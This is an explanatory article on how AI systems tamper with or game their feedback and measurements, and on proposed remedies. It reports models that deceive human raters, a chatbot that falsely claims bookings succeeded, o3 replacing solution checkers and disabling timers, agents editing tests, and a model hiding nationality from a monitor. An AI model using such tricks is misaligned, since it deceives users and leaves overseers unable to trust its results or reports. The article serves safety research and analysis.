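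## How can human feedback be tampered with, and can it be protected?

When a person does the grading, that person is part of the measurement process. The state of the world affects what the rater sees, which affects what they believe and therefore how they rate. An AI system can interfere at each step, for example by hiding an error message, inventing evidence for a wrong answer, or gradually changing what the rater likes. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games because the user's preferences are then easier to predict and satisfy.

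Developers often use ratings to train a reward function, so an agent that influences the raters may also change how it is rewarded later, which is called feedback tampering. An agent can also tamper with feedback without involving a rater. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which always gives it the maximum reward. A model can also change a rater's belief by giving good evidence, and when such persuasion becomes tampering is a separate question.

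### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its work. In its examples, an agent carries out tasks in a terminal, and the rater sees only a log file.

Let J be the average true value of the agent's work, E⁺ the average amount by which raters overestimate it, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

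average rating = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose training produces a policy that is worse than the best one but gets ratings at least as high. Its J is lower, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, which means raters overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. *Deceptive inflation* means raising the rating by increasing overestimation. *Overjustification* means doing worse work to avoid being underestimated.

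Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and a rater who sees a log without errors thinks success is 80% likely. The rating is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the installation fails, the agent can raise its rating from −1 to 0.6 by discarding the error messages, which is deceptive inflation. If the installation succeeds, the agent can print a long record that proves it. If the extra text is a nuisance that lowers the value by 0.1, the rating rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the true value falls from 1 to 0.9, which is overjustification. With a more suspicious rater, the agent gains less from hiding errors but has more reason to supply unnecessary proof.

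### Models that learned to mislead people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human judgments makes wrong answers harder to spot. The researchers trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and write programs.

For the questions, the reward came from a model of human judgments. One version learned from people's ratings of answers to similar questions, and the other from general preferences on a public site where users compare chatbots. There were too few ratings of programs to train such a model. People in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

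Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. Approval rose, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns count only cases where both versions of the model were wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before | Wrong outputs judged correct, after |
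|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

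The raters had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was probably the cause. But raters with more time or expertise might have caught more errors.

A chatbot that learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down has more information about its raters than the models in that study, which knew nothing about the individual raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot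 mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users described temptations such as taking drugs. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and these users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

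Two countermeasures worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced harm in the second setting only slightly, although the model did better on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Simulated users may reward things that real people would not, but a similar problem reached real users in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A small trial had suggested that users liked the new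 version. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

The formal remedies try to remove the agent's reason to influence its reward function. Everitt and colleagues apply them to the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the agent itself can change the points. At first, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. A user on the agent's direct route corrects the reward function when the agent passes, but the agent can avoid this by walking around the user.

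Let Θ_t stand for the reward function in force at time t. An ordinary agent receives the reward R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world, so it can gain along the path

A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2.

In *current-reward-function optimization*, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function. At time k it maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over all later times t. An agent that now values only rocks gains nothing by arranging to get points for diamonds later, because its current reward function gives no reward for diamonds.

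A later reward function still affects what the agent will do later, which leaves another path:

A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3.

An agent that plans around such changes has a reason to preserve its current reward function, since a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. Another version ignores the changes and plans as if its current reward function would choose all its future actions, so it has no reason to seek or avoid correction. The second version is better if the designer expects to make corrections, while the first protects the reward function from accidental changes.

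These conclusions depend on three assumptions:

- **Private.** The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people can inspect it, since the agent might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.
- **Uninformative.** The reward function gives no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction.
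- **State-based.** The reward function judges states of the world, not what reward function the agent will have later.

The agent that plans around changes needs all three. The agent that ignores them needs only the first and third.

### Learning the intended reward function

An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them. Another approach is to let the agent learn its reward function from people while preventing it from steering what it learns. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues distinguished two ways such learning can go wrong. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward function it learns on average. It is *influenceable* if the result depends on the agent's actions, not only on facts about the world.

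For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether a truck delivers rocks or diamonds, and the user rewards one or the other based on the same coin. An agent that can replace the user's decision with "always rocks" can rig the process. If the agent can only swap what heads and tails mean to the user, it can't rig the process, because each reward function still has a 50% chance. But it can make the reward match the delivery, so the process is influenceable. Everitt and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" for a process whose expected result doesn't depend on the agent's actions, which is closer to what Armstrong's group calls unriggable.

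In *direct learning*, the agent's goal is the intended reward function, which it can't observe or change. The user's words and actions are only evidence about that function. This evidence can affect the agent's reward only by changing what the agent does, so the agent has no reason to distort it and may have one to make it more informative. The three assumptions now apply to the evidence: it must not affect the world directly, the intended function must carry no information about how the world will develop, and the rewards must not depend on the evidence.

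This design needs a correct model of how people's answers relate to what they want. The agent can't learn that model from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply the model. If the model is wrong, the agent may treat answers from someone it has manipulated as reliable, or treat a genuine correction as a mistake. Even with a correct model, the agent might interrogate the user forcefully to get better evidence.

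A *counterfactual reward function* is the one the agent would have received if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Manipulating the user doesn't change what they would have said if the agent had left them alone. Under the same three assumptions, the agent may still have an incentive to make the actual function more informative about the counterfactual one. It also has to predict what the user would have said, which requires people to respond the same way in both cases. It may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

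| Design | Path removed | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | None | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth +1 and collects both |
| Current function, plans around changes | From later reward functions directly to reward | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignores changes | Also from later reward functions to later actions | Passes the user and collects diamonds |
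| Direct learning | From actions to the reward function | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | From the actual reward function directly to reward | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

Designers can combine these approaches. An agent could learn the intended function directly but ignore possible changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch it off, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

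These remedies would not have prevented what Wen and colleagues observed. Their reward function already rewarded convincing wrong answers, and it stayed fixed during training, so the model had no later change to cause or avoid. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that preventing tampering does not settle how to specify a good reward function.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

*Decoupled approval* changes which action a rating reinforces. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that asks a supervisor how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Ordinarily the agent learns from a rating of the action it takes, so if that action tampers with the rating, the false rating reinforces the tampering. With decoupled approval, the agent's policy independently draws one action to take and another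 to ask about, and the rating reinforces only the action it asked about.

For example, suppose the agent can collect an apple, which deserves a rating of 1, or push a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. At first it does each half the time. An ordinary agent sees a rating of 1 after collecting and 10 after pushing, so it learns to push. With decoupled approval, the agent pushes the button half the time whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Collecting gets 6 and pushing gets 5, so the agent learns to collect.

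In general, let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its correct rating, c the added error, and g(k) the direction in which training adjusts the policy to make k more likely. The average adjustment is

E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)].

The action that causes the error is independent of k, so the error separates from g(k). The average of g(k) is zero, since making one action more likely makes the others less likely. So, on average, the agent learns as if nobody had tampered.

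This works only if tampering raises or lowers all ratings equally. It fails if an action can improve only its own rating, as when a model persuades a rater that one particular answer is right.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. The agent's task was to collect apples, but it could also push or carry the two blocks whose distance apart stored its rating. Moving one block falsified the next rating, and moving the other falsified every rating from then on.

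| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval methods in the table used policy gradients. Decoupled approval did somewhat worse with Q-learning. The agent tampered in 12% of episodes, compared with 26% for Q-learning without decoupling.

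An agent whose rewards were secure still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the remaining tampering under decoupled approval may have been accidental. Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from using approval rather than from decoupling it. Agents with ordinary approval didn't go looking for blocks, but they tampered with blocks they came across while collecting apples.

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in small steps that the detector missed. The approval ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test fallible human supervisors. A person might also find it harder to rate actions whose results they never see.

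### Approving plans instead of rewarding results

The short-sighted agent in *MONA* also learns from approval, but without decoupling. It gains nothing from preparing to tamper later unless its overseer approves those preparations. The overseer approves actions that seem useful for later steps, so the agent can still learn multi-step tasks.

One of its tests uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box pushed in earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both into the hole and earn a second point. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the total step penalty is at most 0.5 points, which is less than the second box earns.

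Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while an agent that looked only one step ahead and received reliable approval ratings pushed in a single box. MONA training also eliminated the blocking in an agent that always blocked the camera at the start. The simulated overseer's ratings came from a policy that already did the task correctly, although the method still worked when the ratings contained some random errors. With very noisy ratings, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task.

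Two experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model show the trade-offs MONA can involve. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on separate, reliable tests.

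In the other experiment, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then used its summaries to decide on the loans. In the invented data, the applicant's finances matched the "correct" decision 70% of the time, and nationality always matched it. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher because the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the monitor did not notice the hints.

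The designers wanted the lower reward in these cases, but MONA may also miss good plans that no overseer understands. *MONA* cites a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. The paper doesn't recommend the method for the models of early 2025, in which developers could still detect and correct reward hacking.

The overseer must also judge a plan before seeing its results. When the researchers instead based approval of a loan summary on the decision a separate, unchanging model made using it, the agent again learned to encode nationality.

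This conflicts with a 2025 proposal by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of an answer's consequences before they rate it. A user who learned that no ticket existed would probably stop rewarding the chatbot's lie. MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering answer can earn a high rating immediately. But *MONA* argues that rating answers by their outcomes brings back the incentive to tamper over several steps, and recommends finding other ways to help raters judge single answers.

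## Where does legitimate influence end and tampering begin?

Developers who show raters a simulation of an answer's consequences do so to change how the raters judge the answer. Many other useful actions also change a measuring channel, such as a robot wiping its lens or turning its camera, a programmer correcting a faulty test, or an assistant explaining a result to the person who will grade it. A rule against changing the channel would forbid all of these. Prohibiting any change to the measurement itself would forbid nearly everything, because useful work affects measurements too.

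Kumar and colleagues admit that tampering is hard to define precisely, even though particular cases seem clear. In one of their examples, a personal assistant gets its feedback from a survey on the user's screen. Magnifying the screen for a user is ordinary, but it also affects the feedback if it makes parts of the survey harder to notice. At least four criteria might settle such cases.

### The channel stays within its intended range

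Everitt and colleagues judge tampering with a reward function's input by whether the agent has pushed the input channel outside the range of variation its designer intended. They judge tampering with the reward function itself by a set of conditions under which the user expects that function to match the intended one. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the conditions are that the agent does not step on the tiles that set the points and does not walk around the user who would correct them. An agent that walks around the user has tampered even though it leaves the reward function unchanged, because it has prevented a correction.

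The same steps wouldn't be tampering in a grid where the tiles and the user had no such role. So to identify tampering, an observer has to know what the designer expected as well as the agent's movements and rewards.

Makers of measuring instruments write these expectations down. JCGM, an international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines a category of operating conditions that must hold for an instrument to perform as designed. These conditions usually specify ranges for the quantity being measured and for anything else that affects the reading. A kitchen scale might be rated for loads up to 5 kilograms and temperatures between 10 and 30 degrees.

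### The measurement still responds to the goal

Another criterion is whether the measurement M would still change if somebody changed the goal state G. This is close to a definition of validity from psychology. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. In the notation of causal models, the criterion is whether P(M | do(G=g)) changes with g. The table gives invented figures for the vault's camera.

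| Camera | Shows a diamond when there is one | Shows a diamond when there is none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Dirty lens | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Photograph over the lens | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Fake picture only when the vault is empty | 90% | 100% | −10 points |
| Software that reports a diamond when in doubt | 100% | 20% | 80 points |

It is more sensible to require that the response does not get weaker than to require that these probabilities stay the same, because the second rule would count wiping a dirty lens as tampering. But the difference between the probabilities is not enough to judge by. The software in the last row has the same difference as the clean lens but shows a diamond in twice as many empty vaults, so the owner has to decide which errors matter.

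This criterion can also be stricter than the designer would be. It counts against a robot for merely turning its head, because the camera stops responding to anything that leaves its view.

### The agent does no worse than a baseline

Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep its feedback mechanism working. In REALab they instead measure corruption, the difference between the feedback value written to a register and the value later read from it. Some corruption is accidental, as when an agent explores at random, and some affects only feedback that is irrelevant to the task. They therefore recommend comparing both an agent's corruption and its true performance with those of a baseline agent. This comparison can show that one design tampers more than another, but not whether a particular action was tampering.

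Choosing a baseline is harder when the channel includes people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses systems that recommend news or posts. If the baseline is the user's original state, a recommender that keeps someone well informed counts as harmful, because it changed their beliefs. Another baseline is how the user would have changed without the recommender. But the user might then have seen random posts, the newest posts, a competitor's choices or nothing at all, and some of these could have made their views more extreme.

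### An informed overseer would endorse the change

Another possible test is whether the overseer would accept a change after learning what the agent did to the channel and why. With this test, the designer doesn't have to foresee every harmless change. However, the overseer's answer may depend on when they are asked. A user who now depends on addictive games may approve of the assistant that introduced them. Kumar and colleagues' formal version of this example uses the preferences the user would ideally have had before any manipulation, which nobody can observe directly.

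Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people both before and after a system influences them. A company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its site next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The researchers note that the company may have a financial reason to ignore the answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a more general difficulty. It compares eight ways to define alignment when an AI system can change people's preferences, and each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious.

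### When does persuading a rater become manipulation?

A rater's judgment is part of the measurement channel, and good evidence is supposed to change it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs. Manipulation can also rely entirely on true statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

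One account describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives alone don't settle whether a system is manipulative, since a system may never act on an incentive, and an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance. The other three dimensions are disputed, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

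If a definition of manipulation leaves out intent, it covers a system that tried something harmful once while exploring at random. If it includes intent, it requires a way to find intent in a machine. Carroll and colleagues review a definition by Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had an alternative, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to establish in a language model because its model of the world isn't stored in a form that outsiders can read. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers attributing intent on other grounds, such as the aims of the designers, the product or the user. It also considers relying on whether someone could have foreseen the effects, as negligence law does.

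Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that a guilt trip is manipulative even when it is not hidden. They still regard covertness as a useful sign of manipulation.

Whether influence is harmful depends on values. Changing the default on an organ donor form changes how many people register, largely because of inertia, and many would call the result beneficial. Some researchers avoid the question of harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include a program that chooses maths exercises, which is useful only if it changes what pupils believe.

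Manipulation and tampering also don't always occur together. The auditors in Gujarat knowingly reported false readings for the plants that paid them, so this was tampering even though nobody had manipulated the auditors. Conversely, a frightening warning might bypass a rater's reasoning and still make the rater check the work more carefully.

### Five cases

The table applies the four criteria to the same cases. Here, the response criterion requires only that the response does not get weaker. For the baseline criterion, each case is treated as an agent's regular behavior, because REALab's comparison does not apply to single actions.

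| Case | Intended range | Response to the goal | Baseline | Informed endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a dirty lens | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Repairing a broken unit test | Tampering if the designer wanted the file left alone | Legitimate if the repair is correct | Legitimate if it reduces wrong verdicts | Probably legitimate, if the agent reports it |
| Writing code that passes only the listed tests | Legitimate | Depends on how a program comes to be wrong | No corruption, but poor true performance | Overseer objects |
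| Persuading a rater with true but selected facts | Depends on what the designer wanted raters to hear | Tampering | Depends on the baseline | Overseer probably objects |
| Behaving well only when inspected | Depends on whether the conditions cover the agent's conduct | Tampering | No corruption, but poor true performance | Overseer objects |

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents nine problems with defective tests, such as tests that rejected valid answers. Agents edited the test files in 95 of 1,440 runs. The submitted program was correct in 70 of these runs. In 10 it was wrong but passed the edited test, and the other 15 fell into neither group. Gomez counts all 95 as reward hacking because a rule about actions is unambiguous and researchers can set it in advance. Someone who judges by the outcome would count only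 the 10. Neither count shows how many edits were proper repairs, since an agent could make a test accept anything and still submit a correct program. The agents disclosed the edit in only 3 of the 95 submitted answers, so an overseer usually had no chance to endorse it.

Under US law on car emissions, both the purpose and the result of a change matter. The Clean Air Act forbids removing or disabling certain emission-control devices (GovInfo), but makes an exception for repairs and replacements if the device works properly afterward (Justia). A similar rule for unit tests would allow an edit that makes a test accept every valid answer, but not one that makes it accept any answer at all.

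Suppose a program should sort lists. If it drops repeated numbers by mistake, a test with a repeated number will catch the fault, but no test will catch a program that merely stores the right answers for the lists in the tests. Both programs are wrong, so do(G=wrong) could stand for either, though the tests detect only the first. In neither case has the agent changed the tests or the way they run.

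Suppose an assistant knows ten true facts about a plan. Seven are favourable if the plan is good, and three if it is bad. The assistant tells a rater three facts, and the rater approves if at least two are favourable. When the assistant picks at random, the rater approves 82% of good plans and 18% of bad ones. When it picks only favourable facts, the rater approves every plan. The assistant has not lied, but the rating no longer depends on whether the plan is good. Whether this is more influence than a baseline agent would have depends on whether that agent picks facts at random or, like an advertiser, makes the best case it can.

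Volkswagen's software lowered emissions during laboratory tests but did not alter the laboratory's instruments, so whether it counts as tampering depends on the goal. Under the response criterion, it was tampering if the goal is low emissions on the road, but not if the goal is low emissions during the test. Under the range criterion, it was tampering only if the designer's conditions include the assumption that a car runs the same way in the laboratory and on the road.

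### Gaming a scoring rule through an intact channel

Kumar and colleagues distinguish *secure* feedback, which arrives as the supervisor gave it, from *accurate* feedback, which represents what the supervisor really wants. Tampering makes feedback insecure, while gaming exploits feedback that is already inaccurate, as Metoyer's agents did when they repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models, which are models trained to score answers as people would. One of them, based on Llama, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The researchers used two methods to optimize meaningless text for high scores and compared it with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

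| Text | Llama-based model, mean score | Scored above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model, mean score | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Gibberish, first kind | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second kind | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |
| Random text | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |

One high-scoring "story" about a girl and her dog consisted of repeated programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. Random text scored low, which shows that the models reward particular nonsensical patterns that optimization can find, rather than nonsense in general. Exploiting these patterns is gaming, and it is more like the wind gauge that misreads extreme winds than a covered lens. Nobody altered the text on its way to the reward model, the model itself or the score it produced, so securing the channel would not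 have helped.

Other cases are less clear. *Truthgate* (2026) describes how models pass the tests in ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that no program can pass legitimately. Some models edit the tests, which is tampering, and some write special code for the listed cases, which is gaming. Others write programs that redefine what it means for two values to be equal, so a test that checks whether the answer equals 5 can pass for any answer. This changes part of the measurement channel, even though the test file stays the same.

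*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking differently, into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment has bugs or missing constraints. It concedes that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and constraints together define the task. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that sufficiently capable agents will move from exploiting a fixed evaluation to weakening it, by producing work that is harder to assess. The hard-to-read programs in Wen and colleagues' study fit this description. No one had changed the raters' instructions or rating form, but their ratings depended less on whether a program worked.

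### Writing the conditions down

Most of the uncertain entries in the table of cases are uncertain because the designer left something unspecified. For the vault, the designer might write that the camera must point at the pedestal, that anyone may clean the lens but nobody may put an object in front of it, and that the guards must behave the same way whether or not the camera is on. The designer would also need to specify that the goal is the original diamond, because a glass copy would otherwise meet the conditions.

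Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tried to write such conditions for software in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. A *harness* is the program that runs a language model and records its results, and some agents rewrite their own harness. The researchers list seven obligations that these rewrites must meet, including that a stored result match what happened and that every required test be present. They then had a model insert pairs of edits into real code changes. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one violated an obligation, for example by replacing a measured accuracy with 1.0. The labels did not depend on the agent's intent or on whether the edit raised its score.

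When the suspect lines were pointed out, the best of ten automated auditors judged about 90% of the edits correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. None correctly identified the violated obligation more than about 52% of the time.

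## What have AI systems done to their own measurements?

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models trained on a series of tasks built to encourage gaming sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward function. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) describes the result as a progression from sycophancy to more egregious behaviour.

### Models that rewrote the scorer

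In later cases, nobody had set the models up to cheat. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 programming and AI research tasks and described the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to solve programming contest problems. It replaced the function that checked the solutions with one that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program for every problem.

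In another task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed for comparison, and returned it. The code also switched off the instruction that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the timer no longer measured how long the work took. The first case changed the scoring rule and this one falsified the rule's inputs. Both would count as tampering under most of the criteria for separating it from legitimate influence.

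METR found reward hacking of all kinds in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its general collection of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different.

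When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, which suggests that it hadn't misunderstood what people wanted in that case. On some tasks, though, it consistently answered that its actions matched the user's intentions. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

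The model may also have treated the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were welcome, and METR concedes that its high-stakes version was still somewhat contrived. People paid to do the same tasks had a financial reason to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, these people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so METR takes the behaviour as a sign of what the model learned in training, where similar tricks presumably did earn reward. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking in Anthropic's production training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites their work among several studies in which reward hacking learned on some tasks spread to unrelated ones.

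### A bucket that makes the tomatoes look watered

METR could not retrain o3 or vary its tasks at will, and had to find the cheating afterwards. Researchers have more control in a small artificial world, because they can record the true result alongside the measured one. Çağatan and Zhao (2026, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*) gave language models text versions of nine such worlds, which other researchers had designed in 2017 for simpler learning agents.

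In Tomato Watering, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but the grid also contains a bucket that makes every tomato look watered without watering any. The *observed reward* depends on how the tomatoes look to the agent, and the *hidden reward* depends on how many are really watered. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 moves and could see its last four moves.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
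|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Three of the four models altered their own observations enough to create a clear gap between the two rewards. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's two rewards were identical in all five batches of episodes, so it apparently never used the bucket. It also watered the most tomatoes. No model came close to the maximum for either reward. An agent determined to look successful could have scored about 55, four times what GPT-5-mini got.

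The prompts showed each model the grid, its own symbol and the four directions it could move, but didn't mention tomatoes, watering or how the reward worked. Çağatan and Zhao left these out so that models would not recognize a well-known safety test and imitate the right answer. This makes it much harder to say why a model used the bucket. A model that doesn't know it is supposed to water tomatoes can't knowingly choose to make them look watered instead of watering them. It may have walked onto an unfamiliar symbol to see what would happen, or mistaken the symbol for the goal.

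Something similar happened in another of the nine worlds, which tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well there because it did not avoid the tile, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. A similar mistake could produce a bad score in Tomato Watering.

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether stating the task would help, but only in Boat Race, where an agent can collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96. Since Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without being told, they conclude that an unclear task is not the main problem. However, the instruction removed slightly more than half the difference between the two models. The test also used the one model that had shown no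 gap in Tomato Watering. The tomato results therefore establish that language models will alter their own observations when they can, but not that they do it to get reward.

The researchers also trained smaller Qwen models by reinforcement learning in four of the worlds. In one, a shortcut loses points only while a supervisor is present. Before training, the models scored badly on both rewards. Afterwards, a 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this outcome but did not prevent it. The four worlds did not include Tomato Watering, so the experiment does not show whether training would make a language model use the bucket more often.

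### Cheating that spread from agent to agent

Vaid's study is much larger, with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. Each agent had to solve a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one test requires a wrong answer. The instructions explicitly told agents not to modify or bypass tests or write special code for the tested inputs, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish honestly.

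When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The first-round figure depends heavily on one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. Agents may have read the sentence as what the organisers really wanted, and so as overriding the rule against special code.

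The 94% figure has another weakness. An agent saw a cheat only if a teammate had already cheated on the same problem, and that problem may have been unusually tempting to cheat on. Vaid addressed this in later experiments by planting the record of a cheat. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the study, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, so exposure causes cheating in these models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

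When an agent sees that a cheat was accepted, it has reason to think cheating is allowed, and it also learns a method that works. Permission clearly matters, because adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The method seems to matter too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

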